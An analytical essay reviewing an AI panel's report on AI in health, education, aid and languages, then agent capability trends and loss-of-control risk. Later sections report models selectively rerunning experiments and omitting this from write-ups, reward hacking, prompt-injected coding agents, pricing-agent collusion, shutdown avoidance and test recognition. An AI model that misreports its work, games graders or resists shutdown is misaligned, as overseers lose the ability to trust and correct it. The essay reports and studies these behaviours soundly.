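Some of this research took place at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda added reminders for common conditions to its electronic records years before it tried a language model, and that it audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool before developing it further. Penda was therefore much better prepared to adopt AI than most clinics.

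*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, 52 had help from a language model and 51 did not. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some aspects of the officers' decisions did improve. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

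The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. As a rule of thumb, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is

d ≈ √(16 · p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the usual failure rate and n the number of patients in each group. With p = 0.02 and n of about 4,800, d is about 0.8 percentage points. Failures would have had to fall from 2.0% to about 1.2%, a drop of 40%, which is a lot to expect from software that comments on a clinician's work. A trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, NPR (2026) reported.

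The panel, however, writes that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes", which will mislead a reader who takes "outcomes" to mean patients' health. Instead of the trial, it cites a May 2026 preprint by Mateen and colleagues on learning effects from such a tool. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the trial came out on 26 June, only five days before the panel's report. But Mateen's name is also on the panel's membership list, so at least one member presumably knew the result.

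The panel's executive summary also says that front-line workers use AI tools adapted to local languages "to deliver better-quality healthcare services". The example in the body of the report is Rwanda, where health workers responded positively to an application that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. Their response is evidence that they liked the application, but not that it improved care. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) describes a test of models' answers to real questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers, and PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced a "silent" trial, in which the AI doesn't influence care. Both are sensible steps before a model advises on real patients, but neither can show that patients do better.

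The panel also reports, on much weaker evidence, that an AI assistant in a national health application was 93% accurate in triage (the first sorting of patients by need), against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Its source is a trade-press item about a product from the health business of Sber, a Russian bank and technology group. The panel names neither product, and it doesn't say how many patients the test involved or who judged the answers.

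In October 2026, after the panel's report, Microsoft published a far more substantial test of diagnosis in the journal Science. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI describes how its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Gaps this large make it hard to argue that diagnostic skill is what holds AI back. But in the simulation, patients always return for tests and clinics always have the right drug in stock. In Kenya, better decisions didn't produce a measurable gain in patients' health.

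### Tutoring in Türkiye

Schools provide a clearer example of AI that appeared to work but didn't. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them through problems step by step, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor.

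Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without it. The chatbot group probably did worse because they had got answers without doing the work needed to learn the method. The panel calls this an "illusion of competence". A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both products a great success.

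The panel presents the experiment under a heading about tutoring "for durable learning", which somewhat overstates the result. The guided tutor avoided the chatbot's harm but produced no clear lasting gain. In another randomised trial the panel cites, however, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. How well a tutor works probably depends on the subject, the students and the time they spend with it, but two experiments are too few to show how.

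Teachers could steer students towards better uses of AI, but only around a third of teachers used it themselves in 2024, and about 40% had training in it. In a Vodafone Foundation survey of seven European countries, 31% of students said they used AI to generate complete solutions, a worrying habit given the Turkish result.

The panel also writes that AI tools have brought gains where teachers were well prepared. It cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that handed out computers years before today's chatbots. The study, a trial in Peru, found that the laptops had no effect on test scores in mathematics and language. This is good evidence that access isn't enough, but the study doesn't cover AI or prepared teachers.

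### Paying farmers before the drought

Aid agencies have traditionally sent help after a harvest fails, when families may already have sold their animals and tools. Under "anticipatory action", they agree in advance on a forecast that will trigger payments. AI can help make these forecasts earlier or more accurate by combining weather data, satellite images, crop conditions and market prices.

Suppose that an early payment costs C and would avert losses of L if the drought comes. Paying is worthwhile on average when the probability of drought, p, satisfies

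p × L > C

If a payment of $50 would prevent $200 of losses when the rains fail, an agency should pay whenever the probability of that happening exceeds 25%. With a better forecast, the agency makes fewer payments in good years and leaves fewer families without help in bad ones. The 25% threshold is conservative, since a poor family can use the $50 even if the rain arrives.

The panel reports evidence from 12 countries that such programmes gave households more varied diets, more regular meals and steadier access to food. Fewer families skipped meals or had to sell possessions to get by. These are effects on people's lives, which most of the health studies did not measure.

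But these outcomes come from the money and the warning together. A family with cash in hand will eat better whether a neural network or a conventional weather model predicted the drought. Isolating AI's contribution would require making the same payments to two groups, one based on an AI forecast and the other on a conventional one, and the panel reports no such comparison. The panel does say that automated monitoring can cut the time needed for reports from weeks or months to hours. That helps only if a government or agency has money ready and has agreed when to release it, which is presumably why the panel insists that these systems be based in national institutions.

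### Languages that AI serves badly

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and language models work well in only a small fraction of them. Models learn from text, so they learn least about languages with little digital text. Models also tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, so the same sentence costs more to process.

In medicine, the danger is a translation that reads well but has the wrong meaning. Nigatu and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of machine translation for healthcare in low-resourced languages*, studied Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In the panel's examples from their work, machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient who reads only Tigrinya is unlikely to notice the first two errors, because the mistranslated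 diagnoses are as plausible as the correct ones. These examples show how serious an error can be, but not how often such errors happen.

One Rwandan project deals with the problem by joining a Kinyarwanda–English translation model to GPT-4, because training a new model for a smaller language costs too much, according to Grand Challenges, a research funding programme. The system translates a question into English, GPT-4 answers it, and the system translates the answer back. If, for illustration, each translation kept the meaning 95% of the time and the English answer was right 90% of the time, the health worker would get a correct answer about 81% of the time (0.95² × 0.90). A model's English score therefore overstates how well it works for a Kinyarwanda speaker. The Kenyan tools avoided this loss because they worked in English.

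The shortage is partly due to underinvestment. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for AI to include them but remain unserved. Anna Korhonen, one of the paper's authors, sits on the panel. If the estimate is right, developers could reach many more people without waiting for a technical breakthrough. For the thousands of other languages, somebody would first have to collect text and recordings, often with speakers' help. Unequal access to computing power makes this harder for the countries where many of those speakers live.

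### The case for task-specific AI

The panel considers task-specific AI easier to govern, so it would limit general-purpose systems in healthcare mainly to administrative work. It also wants guardrails to prevent their accidental use for clinical decisions.

The argument is reasonable. An eye-screening program has one task, so a regulator can measure how many severe cases it misses. People consult chatbots about everything from homework to mental health, and nobody can list all the questions they might ask. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both narrow visual tasks.

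The panel's sources for the claim are poor, though. It cites a 2019 review of the politics of digital farming technologies to support the statement that task-specific systems are easier to govern. One of its two references for the statement that diagnostic AI fits existing regulation is a trial of note-taking software and clinicians' well-being.

The line between the two kinds of AI is also less clear than the panel suggests. The tools in Kenya and Rwanda run on general-purpose language models, as did both products in the Turkish experiment. The tutor was harmless and the chatbot harmful mostly because the designers had given the same kind of model different instructions. It may therefore make more sense to regulate the finished product and the setting where people use it than to sort models into two classes. The panel comes close to this view in its governance chapter, where it says evaluators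 should test the whole deployed system, including its users.

Regulators have been approving narrow medical AI for some time. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared its first retinopathy program in 2018, and Verily announced European certification for the one used in India in 2019. But approval has not guaranteed much public checking afterwards. Brant and colleagues believe their 2025 study was the first large published analysis of how any approved eye-screening AI performed in routine use.

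## What AI agents do and how fast they are improving

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a tutoring program or a diagnostic tool gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls agents a "step change" for governance, because most existing oversight is designed on the assumption that a person decides how to act on an AI system's output.

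### From a goal to a series of actions

Most current agents consist of a language model and some ordinary software around it. This software is usually called a "scaffold", including in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the overtime calculation in a payroll program. The scaffold gives the model this goal and a list of tools, such as tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model writes a plan and then a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next request based on everything so far. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

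In the payroll case, the agent might find the overtime rule, change a line, run the program's tests and get two error messages. Those messages go into the text too, so the model can use them in its next attempt. The model is still predicting tokens, but some of the tokens now set off actions. An agent can also start other agents and give each part of the job.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate from step to step, as they do in generated text. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. A user would hardly notice the improvement from 99% to 99.9% in a single answer, but it increases the length of task the agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

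Agents can also recover from errors. One that makes an error on 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten, has an effective error rate of 0.1% and so also finishes 100 steps 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) attributes much of the recent progress to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, which is consistent with this arithmetic. But the arithmetic is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that steps are independent. An agent that misunderstands the goal at step three can carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

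### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

That METR paper introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

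P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here T is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When T equals H, the chance of success is one half. The name "time horizon" is a little misleading, since H measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

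In its executive summary, the panel cites a study in which the best systems' horizon on software tasks doubled every four to seven months. A chart in the body of its report gives 6.6 months for the long-run trend and 4.6 months since October 2024. If the doubling time is d, a horizon that starts at H₀ reaches, after t months,

H = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. For November 2026, the formula gives about 8 hours at the slower rate and 20 hours at the faster one. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models exceed both figures, reaching up to 27 hours, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The panel had predicted in July that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Within five months, agents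 could complete tasks that take days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) goes a bit further than the 27-hour figure, which is about three and a half eight-hour days.

These numbers are not fully consistent. Doubling every 3.6 months for 20 months would have given 47 hours, while growth from 1 hour to 27 implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. Growth may have sped up along the way, but METR also changed its tasks, so the one-hour starting point and the latest figure of 27 hours come from different tests. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was still too few long tasks, and from May METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

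### How far to trust the trend

Estimates of individual models' horizons are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered this much too conservative. In November METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to the January forecast, although on harder tasks.

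The rate of growth is easier to establish than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Because the growth is exponential, if METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the true horizons would grow at the same rate but run one doubling time, about four months, behind. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler notes one such error that the available data can't rule out: METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

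Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Models could therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. If anything, this makes the growth since March 2025 more impressive, because it began at one-hour tasks, beyond the range where progress was easier.

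If the latest trend held, agents would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, around September 2027, or in the spring of 2028 at the panel's slower rate. METR originally projected 2030. But most month-long jobs involve other people, and METR has pointed out that its earlier tasks required no interaction with anyone, so it is unclear what a one-month horizon would mean for such jobs.

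### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

The most important qualification is that these time horizons are for a 50% success rate. If, for illustration, β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. Nobody knows the real horizon for 99% success, because METR would need roughly 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure it. Some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

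METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, and software can check most of the answers. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

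Work that requires judgement is harder for agents. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), retelling a story from MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

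A stronger criticism comes from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about agents' work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap had been widening. Part of the gap comes from differences in the tasks, since staff presumably give agents vaguer work than METR does. Naam also used horizons he inferred from other benchmark scores, so METR's own measurements may be less far off. Even so, his comparison is a better guide than the 27-hour figure to what an agent will do in an ordinary office.

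### Agents on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Reviewers judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

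An agent that fails on most projects can still be worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, while running an agent and checking its work costs $60. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, saves money on average if the agent's success rate exceeds 60/500, or 12%. At a 2.5% success rate the client would lose money on average, but at 41.3% the average cost falls to about $354. This assumes the client can tell good work from bad, which takes some expertise for many projects.

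Employers may expect more than freelance clients do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Employees know which shortcuts their colleagues would object to and what went wrong in last month's project. Freelance briefs can't rely on that knowledge, which may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

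### Agents that do AI research

Progress in agents could matter most in AI research, because it could speed up further progress. The panel cites RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. It writes that agents outperform human researchers on tasks taking up to two hours, and that success rates fall on tasks taking eight. The original experiment, published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, instead gave people and agents the same tasks and varied the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. People kept finding improvements after the agents of 2024, which started fast, had stalled. The panel rightly calls these results a lower bound on what agents can do. Kinniment and colleagues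 found that by November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

MLE-Bench, the panel's other example, consists of 75 past data science competitions. At its launch in 2024, the best system won a medal in 16.9% of them, and by February 2026 the figure was 64.4%, according to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of such benchmarks. In the same summary, agents trail human developers on PostTrainBench, where the task is to improve small language models through further training. The best agents achieved gains of 25% to 28%, about half of the 51% that human developers had achieved.

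In all of these tests, the agent is told what to improve. To find out whether agents could invent something, Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips.

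Neither model came close to matching SDPO. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The method appeared to combine techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The models' accounts of their work are perhaps more worrying than the scores. Both models reran almost identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up and Sol left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up time the agent was meant to save.

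Newer models did better. SDPO was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of it. Neither model matched the original, and nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The agents therefore not only lacked ideas but also struggled to make a known one work. Epoch tested just one invention, so the 15% figure could be quite different for another.

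A test with real unanswered questions ended similarly. In what they called a "shadow evaluation", researchers gave a well-equipped agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to judge the outcome. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement.

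### Whether AI progress will feed on itself

The panel also writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its source is a Google post, so the figure covers only one company. The figure is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes that part four times faster, their work as a whole becomes only 1.43 times faster.

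Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research and produce still better models sooner. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites coding as part of the evidence for this. Most people the newsletter's author meets at frontier companies now program entirely through AI, which often also writes the tests and checks the code. The summary of benchmarks mentioned above gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by 2028.

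Whether the loop accelerates depends on two quantities. Suppose each generation of models makes research s times faster than the one before, but the next improvement takes h times as much work. The time between generations then changes by

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ · h/s

If s is 1.5, h is 1.2 and the first generation takes 12 months, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If s is 1.2 and h is 1.5, they take 15, 19 and 23 months. AI makes research faster in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first. Evidence that AI helps researchers therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop will accelerate.

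There is good evidence that s is now well above 1. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours of active work making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, which suggests that h is not yet very large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation.

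Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has published measurements of how well 13 of its models, before any later training, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the average error, log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This shows an acceleration at one company, but not its cause, which could be AI's help with research, more computing power, better data or a human insight.

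OpenAI's data on its own experiments has the same ambiguity. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, as staff used the company's coding agent more and also got more computing power, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company expects two limits. Tasks that are hard to automate will fill more of researchers' time as agents take over the easy ones, and computing power may run short as other obstacles disappear.

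The case against the loop rests on those limits and on agents' poor judgement about what to try, but it is weaker than it looked a year ago. Progress at the leading companies appears to have roughly doubled in speed while agents were still bad at inventing methods, so automating the engineering alone may speed up progress considerably. But if people still have to choose the direction and check the results, the gain from faster engineering will eventually run out. For progress to keep accelerating, agents would also need better judgement, and the published evidence mostly shows them failing at it.

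### Agents among other agents

Agents act on what they read, and attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, which is a maximum and not a typical rate. An agent can also fail because of what other agents do. (Agents that deceive people or pursue goals of their own are a separate problem.)

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure among interacting agents, and the panel adopts its list. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, as when two agents maintaining a website keep undoing each other's changes. In conflict, agents have different goals and harm each other or bystanders. For example, agents bidding for the same scarce hospital supplies could drive up the price for everyone. In collusion, agents cooperate when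 they shouldn't. Two shops' pricing agents might each learn that a price cut brings immediate retaliation and settle on high prices without being told to.

Each agent in these examples could pass a safety test by itself. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form almost half a million, not counting larger groups. The panel says the risks from combinations of agents are still poorly understood, and the evidence for them is more limited than that on single agents.

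### Why a human reviewer at every step may not help

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. The panel warns that a reviewer at every step, or at the end of a workflow, does not automatically improve outcomes, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent gets a share p of its steps right. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong steps, but also spoils a share b of the right ones by rejecting them and substituting something worse. The new success rate per step is

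p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a reviewer corrects 70% of its mistakes but spoils 1% of its right steps, the success rate per step falls to 98.7%. The chance of finishing 100 steps without an error drops from 37% to 27%. The reviewer makes the result worse despite catching most of the mistakes, because there are 99 right steps for every wrong one. To improve the result, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than one right step in 140. If the agent improved to 99.9%, the limit would be about one in 1,400, so reviewers have to get better as agents do.

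Having a person approve each step also has practical problems. Someone who has approved 90 harmless actions in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Individual steps can also look fine when the whole is wrong. In Epoch's experiment, each rerun was an ordinary training run, and the problem was how the models selected and described the results. A reviewer who takes two minutes per step needs more than three hours for 100 steps, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

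The panel recommends using people where they have an advantage over automatic checks, namely on tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, require ethical judgement or produce work that software can't yet verify. In the payroll example, tests can check the arithmetic, while a person decides whether the overtime rule matches the employees' contract and approves the first payment. It would also help if people could reverse an action, because they could then still fix some mistakes they catch late. The panel wants oversight to become a measurable requirement, with stated expectations about when people intervene, what they can undo and who is accountable.

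Accountability is the least settled of these. If the payroll agent underpays 3,000 people, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the scaffold, the employer who switched off a confirmation step, or whoever wrote a misleading document that the agent read. The panel says that liability rules need to account for attribution and operational control, roughly who caused the harm and who could have stopped it. With agents, these may well be different parties. If the model had a flaw, the developer could have found it but never saw the payroll, and the employer who could have stopped the payments may have had no way of knowing about it. Without a record of what the agent read and did at each step, a court would have trouble establishing even who caused the harm.

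## How people could lose control of AI agents

People can find and correct the payroll agent's mistakes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for a worse situation, in which people have no reliable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. The panel discusses this danger in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its September 2026 brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

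When the panel released the brief, Bengio said people could lose control of an agent if it has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing that goal, and is in an environment that lets it do so. A misaligned goal is one that differs from what developers or users intended. The panel uses "goal" as shorthand for whatever an agent's behaviour works towards, without claiming that the agent has humanlike wishes.

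For example, suppose training has left the payroll agent with a tendency to make the tests pass whether or not the pay is right. Employees will lose money only if the agent also has the skill to rig the tests convincingly and access to the live system. If it programs badly, somebody will notice the rigged tests and reject them. If it programs well but works on a sealed copy of the software, the damage stays in the copy.

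One can write the chance that a single run goes wrong in this way as

p = g × c × e

Here g is the chance that the agent pursues an unintended goal, c is the chance that it can then carry out that goal, and e is the chance that its surroundings then let it. With made-up values of 5%, 20% and 10%, their product p is 0.1%. But companies run agents in large numbers, and over 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

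Halving any of the three factors halves p, so developers have three places to intervene. But the factors aren't independent, because a more capable agent also finds gaps in its surroundings that a weaker one would miss. If c rose to 80% and this pushed e up to 20%, p would be eight times as high, even if the agent's goals and the company's security were no worse than before.

### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

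In a blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes a possible mechanism and calls his explanations hypotheses. A model first learns to imitate text written by people with goals, so it picks up patterns of goal-directed behaviour. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a grader scores the model's outputs. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another model that predicts what human raters would approve of.

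In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters θ after each attempt by

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to task x, r is the grader's score, b is the average score and η sets the size of the step. Outputs that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The developer's intention appears nowhere in the formula. It affects training only through the score.

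A grader usually rewards what the developer wanted. Suppose it does so in 98 tasks out of 100 and rewards something else in the other two. A model that always does what the developer wanted scores 98, while one that does whatever the grader rewards scores 100. The two models behave identically in the 98 tasks, but training favours the second because it scores higher on the other two.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, and reward tampering when it interferes with the scoring process itself. Let q_h be the chance of succeeding by honest work, q_c the chance that a shortcut would fool the scorer, and d the chance that a separate check catches the shortcut and gives it zero. The shortcut then has the higher expected score whenever

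q_c(1 − d) > q_h

If honest work succeeds 5% of the time and the shortcut would fool the scorer 60% of the time, the check has to catch about 92% of shortcuts before honest work scores as well on average. If the task is impossible, honest work never succeeds, and only certain detection or a penalty for cheating will remove the shortcut's advantage. Developers who include impossible tasks by mistake may therefore train a model to cheat.

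### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

It is hard to tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whether it is doing what its developers want or what its grader rewards. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

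The researchers instilled these beliefs by training the model further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, with about 4,600 for each belief. For one copy of the model, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For a second copy, these preferences were reversed. The users' preference had to oppose the grader's because a helpful model could otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

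They then compared how often each copy used a given style f:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

R is the share of answers that use f, and logit R means ln(R/(1 − R)), which keeps the measure from flattening out near 0% or 100%. A positive Δ means the model's answers favor the grader. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time.

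The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law, the results changed comparatively little or not at all. So training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more suggestible.

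The researchers also gave the model a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. The gap was smaller for an early version, at 40% and 24%.

The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the experiment didn't make an honest model dishonest. The model mostly stopped breaking its promises when it had learned that honesty would score better, and a company that saw only the 9% might think it had an honest model.

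Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and 86 points in versions of it that others had trained to exploit their tests.

These results are good evidence that reward training can teach a model to please its grader. They cover only coding tasks, and the o3 versions differ from the product OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority. A model that is sensitive to its grader is still very different from one with ambitions of its own. However, the method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

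### Shutdown, deception and tests that models recognise

According to a summary by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel reported in July that AI systems in controlled laboratory settings overrode their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel added that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions.

An agent can learn to avoid being switched off even if nobody rewards it for surviving. If it scores only for finished work, it scores nothing when someone switches it off halfway, so training on that score can favour actions that keep it running. Bengio calls staying in operation an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps an agent achieve almost any other goal. Agents may also learn self-preservation by imitating human writing, where it is a common theme.

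The panel also reports that some models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share m of real cases, recognises a share a of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will then measure

measured rate = m(1 − a)

If m is 5% and a is 80%, the evaluator finds violations in 1% of cases, a fifth of the true rate. Recognizing a test can also make the measured rate too high, if the model takes an implausible scenario for fiction and plays the villain.

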